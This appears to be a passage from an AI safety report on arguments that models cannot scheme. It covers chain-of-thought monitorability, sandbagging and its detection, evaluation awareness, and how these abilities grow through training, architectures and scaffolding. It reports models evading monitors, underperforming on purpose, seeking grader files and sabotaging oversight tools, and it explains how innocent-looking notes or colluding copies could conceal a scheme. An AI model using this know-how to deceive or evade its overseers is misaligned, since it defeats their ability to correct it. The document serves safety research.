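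The horizon measures how difficult problems are by how long they take people, so a thirty-minute horizon doesn't show that a model can do thirty minutes of silent reasoning. A person may need many dependent steps for a problem that the model solves by recognising its type. A developer who wants to know how many steps a model can chain together needs a different test.

Questions that link several facts are a closer test of opaque multi-step reasoning. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to identify France and then recall its capital. (This would be a poor test question, because a model could say "Paris" just because the tower is there.) Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* gives the share of such questions that two models answered correctly with no chain of thought, with and without irrelevant filler text before the answer.

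| | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler contained nothing useful. It could only give the model more room to compute in parallel, not lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because every token passed through the same number of layers. Adding it nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-fact questions, which shows how much a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps can vary at a fixed depth.

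Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the researcher had to force it to answer immediately and marked a response wrong if it came with any reasoning. This might have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned anyway, in which case the scores are too high.

### Whether models can disguise the reasoning they need

The tests described so far use tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. For harder tasks, researchers can let the model write its reasoning and test whether it can hide the content from a monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, that used tasks on which models did well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to evade the monitor while doing the task well.

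OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the change in chain-of-thought monitorability a "substantial decrease".

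In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in controlling what it wrote 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. A model with no such control could hardly disguise its reasoning, though having control is not the same as deceiving.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text. In one test, the model had to solve unrelated maths problems without being detected by a monitor. It solved them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, the test favoured the monitor, because looking for an irrelevant maths problem is much easier than looking for scheming in general.

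Another test gave Astra a coding task and a covert side task, sometimes with a step-by-step guide to the side task. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the guide made evasion substantially easier, although close monitoring of Astra's actions still mostly worked. The commentary adds that, with the guide, Astra could reliably evade a monitor that saw only its chain of thought, but only up to about 10,000 tokens, after which its success fell rapidly.

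The effect of the guide fits the argument from depth. A guide supplies part of the plan, so the model has less to work out and write down. A deployment might accidentally provide similar help, for instance through detailed documentation. A low score in a test without such help would then overstate how much the model has to write down in that deployment.

Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon also suggest that disguising reasoning hurts performance. According to thezvi's account of Google's October 2026 safety report, Argon's chain of thought is readable by default. The model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. We would expect this if hard tasks need long chains of reasoning and disguise interferes with them. But worse performance does not show that the model is unable to do these tasks with disguised reasoning, and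 thezvi's summary does not give the size of the drop.

Most of the findings about Astra also come from tests in which the model had instructions to evade monitoring, which is appropriate for an inability argument. But in some cases, OpenAI saw Astra try to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. OpenAI had not seen this with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's design, which passes some intermediate results back through the same layers without writing them down, may have contributed to the decline. OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline mainly to the model's greater intelligence, and Sheffield and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If OpenAI is right, monitorability can fall a long way with little change in depth, so a developer cannot infer from a stable depth that a model's reasoning is still as easy to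 monitor.

### Reasoning that looks innocent

OpenAI's conclusion that evasion is mostly limited to easy tasks assumes that a model that needs to write will write something incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that a model can write useful notes without incriminating itself. It gives the example of a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read their notebook, but can still use it to record train times and the price of eggs.

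Much of the reasoning a scheme requires may also be part of the model's assigned work. For example, an agent that maintains a company's software has good reason to write down how the system works and which parts depend on each other. If it had a hidden aim, it could use those notes without stating the aim. The only silent reasoning it would need is deciding what to use them for.

This weakens the step from line 2 to line 3. The model may be unable to carry out the scheme without writing, and everything it writes may be readable, yet the text may contain no evidence of scheming. To support line 3, line 2 would have to make the stronger claim that the model cannot take the incriminating steps without writing them down. Those steps could be a small part of the scheme, so a model that cannot reason through the full plan silently may still be able to take them silently.

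A monitor that sees actions as well as reasoning can partly compensate, because a hidden aim has to affect what the model does at some point. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the commentary says that monitors that see both still work reliably on Astra. But the system card, as quoted by The Stack, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decline also affects these monitors.

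### How many hidden steps a scheme needs

The basic decision to scheme may take very few steps. Under Balesni and colleagues' definition, the model must realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and then decide how to respond. A dishonest employee could do this in seconds with three short inferences: they review my work, they would reverse this change, so I will wait until the review is over. The facts behind these inferences may all be in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro answered three-fact questions up to 34% of the time even though it had to recall each fact from training. Recalling facts differs from reasoning about an overseer, but the result gives a developer little reason to assume that three silent steps are too many.

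The model also does not have to complete its silent reasoning every time. When it fails, it carries on with its assigned work and nobody notices. Over many sessions, even a low success rate could be enough.

Carrying out a long scheme is harder. A conclusion the model reaches in its last layers is of little use for the next token, because the calculation for that token starts again at the first layer. The model has to reach the conclusion again or write something that preserves it. In the example with room for 12 steps, a model that needed four steps to work out that it should deceive its overseers would have eight left to decide how. If the overseers changed their methods, it would have to account for that too, and it would eventually run out of steps.

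The level t in the inability argument therefore depends on the kind of scheme. Holding back effort, leaving out an awkward fact or waiting for a better opportunity may take only a few unwritten reasoning steps. A campaign that lasts for weeks and adapts to what the overseers do probably takes more steps than current transformers can manage without writing them down. So a lack of opaque reasoning is better evidence against long campaigns than against brief acts of sabotage, some of which could also do severe harm.

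### Plans made of habits

A model might also behave like a schemer without working anything out at the time. Training could leave it with simple habits, such as being more careful when a prompt mentions a review, leaving its own mistakes out of summaries, and accepting any access it is offered. Each habit takes at most a step or two of reasoning. Together they could give the model more and more access while its overseers saw only its best work. The long calculation would have happened during training, through rewards for whatever worked, so neither a limit on depth nor a chain-of-thought monitor would reveal it.

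Such habits would probably not count as scheming under Balesni and colleagues' definition, but a safety case would have to address them separately, as it would flaws that someone had trained a model to insert into code.

Astra's behaviour shows how hard it can be to tell habits from plans. According to the commentary, when the model knows about a chain-of-thought monitor and is attempting something bad, it shortens its reasoning more than it otherwise would. It may decide to do this each time, or training may have left it with a tendency to write less then. The transcript would look much the same either way, because the reasoning that would distinguish the two is missing.

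A developer could try to distinguish habits from reasoning about overseers by changing the oversight. A model that relied on habits would probably keep behaving as though the old monitoring were in place, because it acquired those habits under the old conditions. A model that reasoned about its overseers would adapt to the new monitoring, and it would have to do some of that reasoning in writing if it could not do it all silently.

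## Whether a model could fake a low score

An inability argument relies on a model's failures, and a model can fail on purpose, just as a student fluent in French can deliberately fail a French exam. A low score therefore shows only that the model did not use the ability in the test. A high score does show that the model has the ability, unless it cheated, because a model without the ability couldn't pass by trying harder.

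Barrett and colleagues object in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that DeepMind listed sandbagging as a possible defeater but gave no argument for ruling it out, used no technique to counter it, and did not work out how far the conclusion would change if it had happened. They add that a stealthy enough model will defeat tests of stealth, and that DeepMind offered no way to tell whether one already had.

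To fake a low score, a model has to recognise the test, see some advantage in failing, and fail without making the testers suspicious.

### Faking by the model and training to the test

A low score can also mislead when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. For example, an agent that has learned in training never to change settings without permission may fail DeepMind's configuration tasks even if it understands its situation well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mention two other accidental causes. A developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and a developer training a model not to refuse requests may end up with one that carries them out badly without saying so. A dishonest developer could also produce the same low scores deliberately.

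Faking a low score requires information about the test, but a model can fail without that information if it learned to fail in training. Proof that a model is incapable of sandbagging would therefore not rule out that training had taught it to fail the test. Outside testers can guard against that by using tasks the developer has never seen and asking for records of the training. These precautions are less effective against a model that can recognise an unfamiliar test.

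Most sandbagging experiments study models that researchers have trained to underperform, because researchers need to know which models are hiding ability to score a detection method. In a common design, the model underperforms unless the prompt contains a password. This model is a substitute for one that decides to fail, but it may be easier or harder to catch.

### How often models recognise tests

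Frontier models often recognise tests of their behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was being tested. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations.

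The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rate of evaluation awareness as significant and said the model did not always put this awareness into words.

Researchers look in a model's activations for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that this method found such awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide, but that is true only if the method misses very little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that internal signs of awareness do not necessarily match what a model says. The two seem to be connected, though, since strengthening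 the internal signal made three open models mention being tested more often. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness in that model.

Anthropic has also suppressed these internal signals to test their effect on behaviour. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts but otherwise had limited effects, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that thinking about tests may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern, with little change in deception or power-seeking. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching. Awareness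 can also worsen behaviour, as when Gemini models have sometimes misbehaved because they concluded that a scenario was a test of deception that they were supposed to pass.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra have a similar weakness. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about other situations. The drop may also overstate the improvement, because a monitor has to notice something to flag it and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

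Testers could try to convince a model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can test a deployed model too. Editing the model's activations worked less well than changing the prompt. However, a model looking for reasons to fail might not believe such statements.

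Most of this evidence comes from tests of propensity, where awareness of being tested can make a model look better behaved. In a capability test, the same awareness could make a model look less able. Capability tests are probably easier to recognise, because a multiple-choice exam, unlike an alignment audit, does not imitate real work. A developer should therefore assume that a capable model will recognise the test, and ask whether it would choose to fail.

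*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they know enough about how the training works. They did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when the system prompt supplied it. The paper concludes that the models are limited by their inclination to act on such reasoning rather than their ability to do so. If so, a developer who trusts low scores is relying partly on the model's propensity, which an inability argument was supposed to avoid.

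### Catching deliberate failure

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection with a game between two teams. The red team trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest, though the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, without training any of the models. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, so it classified only one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

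Reading transcripts did not expose the sandbagger that the blue team missed, because its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. One of the honest models was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, and its ordinary failures looked suspicious because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Spotting sandbagging by eye is difficult in general because whether a low score looks deliberate depends on how capable the testers think the model is, which is what the test is meant to measure.

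Probes of the models' activations did somewhat better. They gave clear signs of deception in the sandbagger whose transcripts had shown none. But other models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team did not trust the result enough to act on it.

Some sandbaggers are easier to catch. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. Jang and colleagues found that a monitor could reliably tell their deliberately failing models from weaker honest ones, even when given only the models' final outputs. They call this encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming.

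*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports an internal signal that detected sandbagging across different sets of questions, but not across different mechanisms for producing it. A detector developed on password-locked models might therefore miss a model that had learned to underperform in some other way.

### What fine-tuning recovers

The blue team later had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model. This restored the full performance of the sandbagger it had missed. The team ran out of time before trying this on the task where the other sandbagger underperformed, but a later check showed that it would have worked there too.

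Even so, the team's final answers were right for only two of the five models. Training had also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This confusion matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know what the model can do after training, not why it did badly before. The argument holds if the score stays low and fails if it rises above the threshold, whether the model was sandbagging or has just learned something. Training may exaggerate the hidden ability, but that errs on the side of caution. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points from a demonstration, although the password had raised its score by only 13.

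The training has to match the test closely to recover hidden performance. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not work reliably on models that underperformed selectively, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing from the sandbagging models.

The training method also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts and learns from those that earn a reward. If it never makes a good attempt, the training has nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by showing the model correct examples.

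Jang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning was much better than reinforcement learning at restoring the performance of two models that underperformed on tests. One model answered biology questions with a search tool and underperformed when the prompt was labelled as a test. Its accuracy on labelled questions fell during reinforcement learning, but ten steps of supervised fine-tuning (a step is one small update to the model's weights) raised that accuracy from 80% to 98%. The other model's code normally passed about 65% of its checks, but only about 20% when the model was shown a sign of a safety test. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore its performance, while about 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning brought it back to normal. A developer who reports that a model still failed after training should therefore say which kind of training it used.

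Fine-tuning may have a reliable alternative. *Reference-Grafting* recovered hidden ability by intervening in activations, without changing the model's weights. On multiple-choice reasoning, it matched fine-tuning in all eleven password-locked models in the study, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a score stays low under both methods, the developer has better reason to believe the score.

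These experiments are far too small to support the confidence a safety case needs. The final auditing game had only two sandbaggers, and a method that works 70% of the time would succeed on both about half the time. In the worked example at the start, a test could miss at most about one in 450 models that have the precursor. To be 95% confident of a miss rate that low, researchers would need to test about 1,350 known sandbaggers without missing one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals.

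### What each defence assumes

Balesni and colleagues describe several ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. Each depends on something the developer would have to establish separately.

| Defence | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Show that the model is incapable of sandbagging | The model cannot do the reasoning that sandbagging takes, even in plain writing |
| Monitor its reasoning during the test | The model cannot disguise that reasoning or do it silently |
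| Fine-tune it on correct examples | The model cannot resist the training, and the examples bring out its best performance |
| Compare it with earlier models | The ability grows predictably, and the models differ only in size and computing power |

Training on examples brings out a model's best performance only if the examples come from a source at least as capable as the model. Examples from another sandbagging model, for instance, will teach it to do badly. The examples must also suit the way the model works. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If every example derives the answer with equations, the training will steer the model away from its best method, and its score may stay low.

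The coding experiment suggests that examples from a weaker source can sometimes be enough. The researchers used only the good examples from a smaller model, and these restored the larger model's performance. This works when testers can recognise a good answer, but it would be much harder for an ability that neither weaker models nor people can demonstrate.

Resisting supervised fine-tuning may be far beyond current models' abilities. Balesni and colleagues discuss gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes its weights. If a model could do this, a low score after fine-tuning would no longer be good evidence of inability.

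Comparing a model's score with those of earlier models can help detect faking because abilities rarely disappear as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of DeepMind's awareness tasks. If a more capable successor solved none, that would be a reason to investigate rather than a reassurance. But successive commercial models differ in data, training and design as well as size, so their scores may change for reasons other than faking.

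### Withheld effort in tests of goal-directedness

For goal-directedness (GD), real and faked low scores look the same because the test measures withheld effort. The GD formula compares a model's result on the whole task with what its skill on smaller tasks would allow, so the crude strategy of doing badly on every task is counterproductive. A model can get a low score only by doing well on the smaller tasks and badly on the whole.

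The tower example shows this. Random choices produce towers averaging 15.0 cm, and a model that measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm might behave in any of four ways:

| Behaviour | Estimated full capability | Actual average | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort on everything | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm | 1.00 |
| Real carelessness when building towers | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.67 |
| Faked carelessness when building towers | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.67 |
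| Faked carelessness on both tasks | 16.3 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.92 |

In the last row, the model also measures single blocks badly on purpose. The researchers conclude that it is a poor measurer making nearly full use of its skill:

GD = (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.3 − 15.0) = 1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92

A model that failed every test would therefore look less capable but not weakly goal-directed. To fake a low goal-directedness (GD) score, it has to work out which tasks measure skill and which measure effort. This protects the test a little, but the formula is public, and a model that knew it could tell the two kinds of task apart.

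Fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two middle rows either. If training raised the average to 16.8 cm, it would show that the model could make the effort, which is true in both rows. For a safety case, the rows differ in whether the model would make the effort again in deployment, which a test score cannot show.

### Hidden awareness

A model needs some situational awareness to fake a low score for it. If neither clumsiness nor training explains a low score, the model either lacks situational awareness or is hiding it, and its behaviour on the test cannot show which.

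The test might still catch a model before it can fake a low score. Suppose a model needs more awareness to hide its awareness than to scheme. As models improved, some would become aware enough to scheme before they could hide it, and they would score high. A developer who tested often enough would see those high scores and could distrust later low ones.

A model may need less awareness to fake a low score than to scheme in deployment. Scheming may require it to find out who reads its logs and when, while failing a test on purpose may only require it to recognise an obvious exam and infer that a low score is useful. In that case, every model aware enough to scheme could also hide its awareness, and the developer would never see a warning.

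Fine-tuning helps most with the knowledge component. Testers can train a model on correct answers to some questions about itself, then ask it others of the same kind. They could also train it on DeepMind's configuration tasks, since examples of finding a setting and changing it are easy to write. But any competent agent might then learn to check the settings even if it didn't understand its situation. Failure after such training would be much better evidence of inability than failure before it, but few modern models would be likely to fail.

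Evidence from inside the model could help a developer tell whether it is hiding awareness or has none. If a model failed a task while its activations showed that it had recognised the test, the developer could not take the failure as a sign that it was unaware. Finding no such signal would be weaker evidence about the model's awareness, because current methods can miss it.

### Concealing the ability to conceal

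Faking a low stealth score takes stealth, because the model must hide from the testers, who are its overseers here, that it is failing on purpose. A model with no stealth could not do this reliably, so successful faking would prove that the low score was wrong. The testers would have that proof only if they discovered the faking.

Faking a low score probably takes little stealth, however. A model that could sabotage a research project undetected would not need that level of skill to fail a sabotage test convincingly, especially if the testers expected it to fail. DeepMind's threshold is top human-level stealth, and a model could probably hide its abilities long before reaching that level.

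Testers can check whether a model could fake a low score by telling it to underperform and seeing whether their monitors notice. GPT-6 Astra sometimes escaped notice in these tests. According to Sify, OpenAI pointed out that Astra was still less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. That is relevant to whether Astra would sandbag unprompted, but a low stealth score would still not be good evidence that Astra lacks stealth ability. If the monitors caught a model every time, the developer would have some reassurance. The model might have let itself get caught, but it would have to realize that getting caught on this test would make its other low scores more believable.

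Fine-tuning is harder to use here. Testers would need examples of successful concealment at the level they want to rule out, and few people could supply them. Testers would also have to secure the copy of the model they had trained to deceive its overseers.

### Silent reasoning and single answers

The ability to reason silently is the hardest of the four precursors to hide, partly because a model cannot fake the depth of its architecture. Tests of silent reasoning are also unusually well suited to fine-tuning, because many ask for a single answer.

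According to Balesni and colleagues, the safest way to fine-tune against sandbagging is to draw the training examples and the test questions from the same distribution, so that both are random samples from one large set. Suppose testers have 2,000 questions that each require linking three facts. They pick 1,000 at random, train the model to give the right answers immediately, and test it on the rest. The model can't tell from a new question whether it belongs to the training set or the test set, so a model that answers well in training would find it hard to fail only in the test. If it still does badly, inability is a more likely explanation.

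In a long task, the test soon stops matching the training. In training the model read examples written by someone else, but in the test it increasingly reads its own earlier words and actions. A model that could recognise its own writing might notice the difference and start underperforming again. If the chance of this were 2% at each step, it would happen in about 64% of 50-step tasks. These figures are only illustrative, and Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether advanced models could exploit the mismatch at all.

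Long tests of the other precursors, including most realistic tests of stealth, have the same problem. So do tests of whether a model can disguise its reasoning in ordinary text, because the model has to write at length. Single-answer tests can therefore give a developer fairly good evidence about silent reasoning, but a low score for disguised reasoning is easier to fake.

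## Whether the absence lasts under further training and new tools

Even if a model did not underperform on purpose, a low score describes only its abilities on the day of the test. Developers then keep training the model and connect it to new tools. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues object that, before the next assessment, the developer will add many of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. An inability argument therefore needs to address how soon each precursor could appear and whether anyone would notice.

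### Persistence

Companies increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks. An agent that gives up halfway usually gets no reward, so training reinforces the runs in which it kept going. This will probably make models more persistent, even if nobody intends it.

Direct measurements of the effect are scarce. The obvious experiment is to calculate a model's goal-directedness (GD) on the same puzzles before and after such training. Everitt and colleagues left reasoning models out of their Blocksworld experiments, so their scores don't cover the models that this training has changed most.

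*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports how training changed a different propensity, taking covert actions. Training OpenAI's o4-mini not to break rules covertly lowered its rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%. Further training on capabilities such as coding then raised the rate to 0.8%. A copy of the model trained to have a hidden goal, sabotaging its successor, became much more likely to act covertly even when this had nothing to do with the goal. Training clearly changes propensities, so a developer cannot assume that a low GD score will stay low after further training.

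Training may also change what a model pursues. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning that companies use for their products increases reward-seeking, doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Barrett and colleagues add that agents may acquire tendencies to preserve themselves or gather resources during this stage. They say a safety case should either exclude models still in such training or explain why these tendencies would not be a risk.

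METR's time horizons are indirect evidence that persistence is growing. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time, and horizons have grown rapidly. But a model can fail a long task by making a mistake or by giving up, and the horizon does not separate the two. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each step right and a 98% chance of carrying on at each step, it will complete about half of the tasks that are 17 steps long. Raising either chance to 99.9% increases that length to about 33 steps.

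A developer would almost certainly notice a large gain in persistence, because customers pay for it. But the company might announce the gain as an improvement without anyone checking whether a safety argument depended on the model lacking persistence.

### Awareness within a single training run

The joint study also measured how fast one part of situational awareness can change. Apollo compared copies of a model saved early and late in an experimental reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The share of test samples in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% in the early copy to 20.6% in the late one.

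According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, the researchers counted only statements like "I'm being tested for my alignment", not remarks that the scenario might be a simulation. By the same strict count, training against covert actions had a smaller effect, raising the rate of such statements from 2.3% to 4.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

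The researchers counted only what the model wrote, so training may have made it more willing to mention tests as well as better at recognising them. But its actions also suggest a real change, because in some scenarios the late checkpoint searched its files for the program that would grade it before looking at its task. Seeking out such facts is the component of situational awareness that question sets hardly test.

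The speaker, who did not know the details of the run, guessed that this happened because some training environments accidentally contained the grader's files, so looking for them earned a higher reward. If he is right, the model learned to look for the files because doing so was useful, without anyone trying to teach it about its situation.

The speed of this rise matters for an inability argument, even though recognising a test is only part of what scheming takes and this model was never meant for release. A developer who tested the early checkpoint and assumed the result would hold until the end of the run would have underestimated the final rate tenfold. The developer would also not know how often to retest, because two checkpoints cannot show whether the rise was steady or sudden.

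The researchers could see this change because they could read the model's reasoning, where it wrote down its suspicions. They also found that reasoning about being evaluated caused o3 to take fewer covert actions. An unnoticed rise in awareness could therefore make a model look better behaved on other tests.

Retesting is also difficult because descriptions of published tests can enter the training data of later models. DeepMind published its tests of situational awareness and stealth, which Barrett and colleagues commend, so a model that solves a configuration task a year from now may have read about it.

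### Better planners and weaker reviewers

A model can become stealthier without being trained in stealth. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model needs creativity and planning to find a way around its overseers that they are not adequately watching. To deceive them, it has to work out what they believe. Companies want both abilities, because an agent that manages a project must plan around obstacles and a good tutor must work out what a pupil has misunderstood. A developer could hardly train these abilities out of a model without making it much less useful.

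Apollo reported no figure for stealth from the two checkpoints, so how fast it changes is harder to judge than for awareness. Stealth can also rise because oversight gets worse, and Barrett and colleagues describe how this could happen gradually. A team first uses a model for low-risk work such as documentation and unit tests. The work is good, so the team gives the model harder tasks and checks its work less, until the model is writing most of the new software with little review.

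Suppose that a careful review misses 2% of covert changes and a hurried one misses 40%. If reviewers check 90% of changes carefully, a covert change has a 5.8% chance of getting through:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058

If they check only half of them carefully, the chance is 21%, so the model is more than three times as stealthy in this deployment without any retraining.

Such a decline is easy to miss. If reviewers find fewer harmful changes this month than last, the model may be behaving better or the reviewers may be paying less attention. The developer could tell which by secretly adding known flaws to the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

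A model might also weaken the oversight of its successors. Barrett and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that helps to maintain safety software. It could alter a vulnerability scanner so that it skips certain files, or slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test. Months later, the company would use the weakened tools to assess a more capable model. The reviewers think this would probably take situational awareness but not much stealth, because people cannot closely check so much AI-written code. They rate its plausibility as low to moderate but rising. This is troubling for an argument that has to be renewed, because the retest itself could be faulty.

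### Architectures that remove the serial limit

Ordinary training does not change how many steps a transformer can take before it has to write something, but a new architecture can change this completely.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the standard transformer with a recurrent network, which passes internal results from one token to the next as well as up through the layers. A calculation can therefore continue across the whole text without becoming readable. With 60 layers and 131,072 tokens, the calculation could take 60 steps up through the layers and about 131,000 steps across the tokens.

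In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the bottom layer after each pass instead of choosing a token. It can repeat this for as long as it would otherwise have spent writing a chain of thought. A looped transformer is a more modest change: it runs through the same layers several times before producing a token.

The table applies Sheffield and colleagues' rules for these designs to the imaginary 60-layer model from the earlier calculation, which had an opaque serial depth of 5,160.

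| Design | What sets the depth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text | One pass through the layers | 5,160 |
| Looped, four passes per token | Depth of a pass × number of loops | 20,640 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | Depth of a pass × number of steps | 5,160,000 |
| Stores and rereads opaque memories | The longest chain of memories | No fixed limit |

With 1,000 latent steps, the model that had room for 12 silent rounds of a chained calculation would have room for 12,000. The developer could then no longer infer from the architecture that a long scheme would leave traces in the text.

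The last row concerns memories stored as internal numbers rather than words. If a model can read such a memory, work on it silently and write it back, the hidden reasoning behind it can grow with every use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model's size then doesn't limit how deep this reasoning can go.

Looping is harder to classify because a looped model may be no deeper than existing models, yet a developer can easily deepen it by adding more loops. A model that goes through 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's depth this way would match years of growth in models that reason in text.

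A model could also acquire hidden reasoning skills through distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow model could learn from a very deep one how to conceal messages in its chain of thought, which it might never have discovered alone. The shallow model's depth would not change, so they want companies to disclose when they use very deep models for distillation.

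### Training that makes written reasoning less informative

A chain of thought can also become less useful to overseers without a change in architecture, for example when training rewards reasoning for how it looks. Suppose a grader lowers the reward whenever a model's chain of thought shows it considering cheating. The model can earn the full reward either by no longer considering cheating or by no longer writing it down. The grader can't distinguish the two, so the training may reinforce either.

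OpenAI's training method is designed to avoid this. In the joint study with Apollo, the graders used for reinforcement learning judged the model's actions without seeing its chain of thought. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, this was meant to keep the model from learning to trick whoever grades its reasoning. The speaker acknowledges that an earlier stage put some pressure on the reasoning, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples selected partly for good reasoning.

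Reasoning can become hard to read even if graders never see it. Before any training against scheming, o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways the researchers could not fully interpret, and skipped the words that usually connect sentences. The speaker suspects that a lot of reinforcement learning with a penalty for length caused this, but is not sure. The model's eventual action did not always follow clearly from its reasoning, and its longest chain of thought was about the length of *Macbeth*.

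Penalising such language may produce tidier reasoning that reveals less, but leaving it alone may produce honest reasoning that nobody can follow. Sheffield and colleagues advise caution about training on the chain of thought for any reason, including to stop a model switching between languages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that training on human text has so far shaped the chain of thought more than reinforcement learning has, but that this could change if companies scale up reinforcement learning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* similarly warns that the model's intermediate drafts, which are mostly understandable today, might not remain so after extensive training that rewards only results.

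These changes are gradual, and a developer who tracked only depth would not notice them.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

An engineer can end the absence of a precursor without retraining the model. Prompts and memory can supply awareness, as the reviewers' scenarios showed. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, can do something similar for persistence. Take the model with a 90% chance of continuing at each step, which would finish a 20-step scheme about 12% of the time. Suppose the software prompts it once more whenever it stops, and it then resumes 90% of the time. Its chance of getting past each step rises to 99%, and it finishes about 82% of the time:

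0.99²⁰ = 0.82

The software needs no hidden purpose for this. Engineers add such reminders so that agents finish their ordinary work.

Running many copies also changes what a model can do. Barrett and colleagues note that a company might give each copy only the access its task requires, yet give the copies together nearly as much access as a network administrator has. If the copies can communicate, they could carry out a plan that no single copy could. Companies designed much of their oversight for a single dishonest employee and may not be watching for copies working together.

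A new memory adds to a model's opaque serial depth if it stores internal numbers. A file of written notes does not, because the notes are readable, although somebody still has to read them. A developer who records only that an agent "now has memory" would miss this difference.

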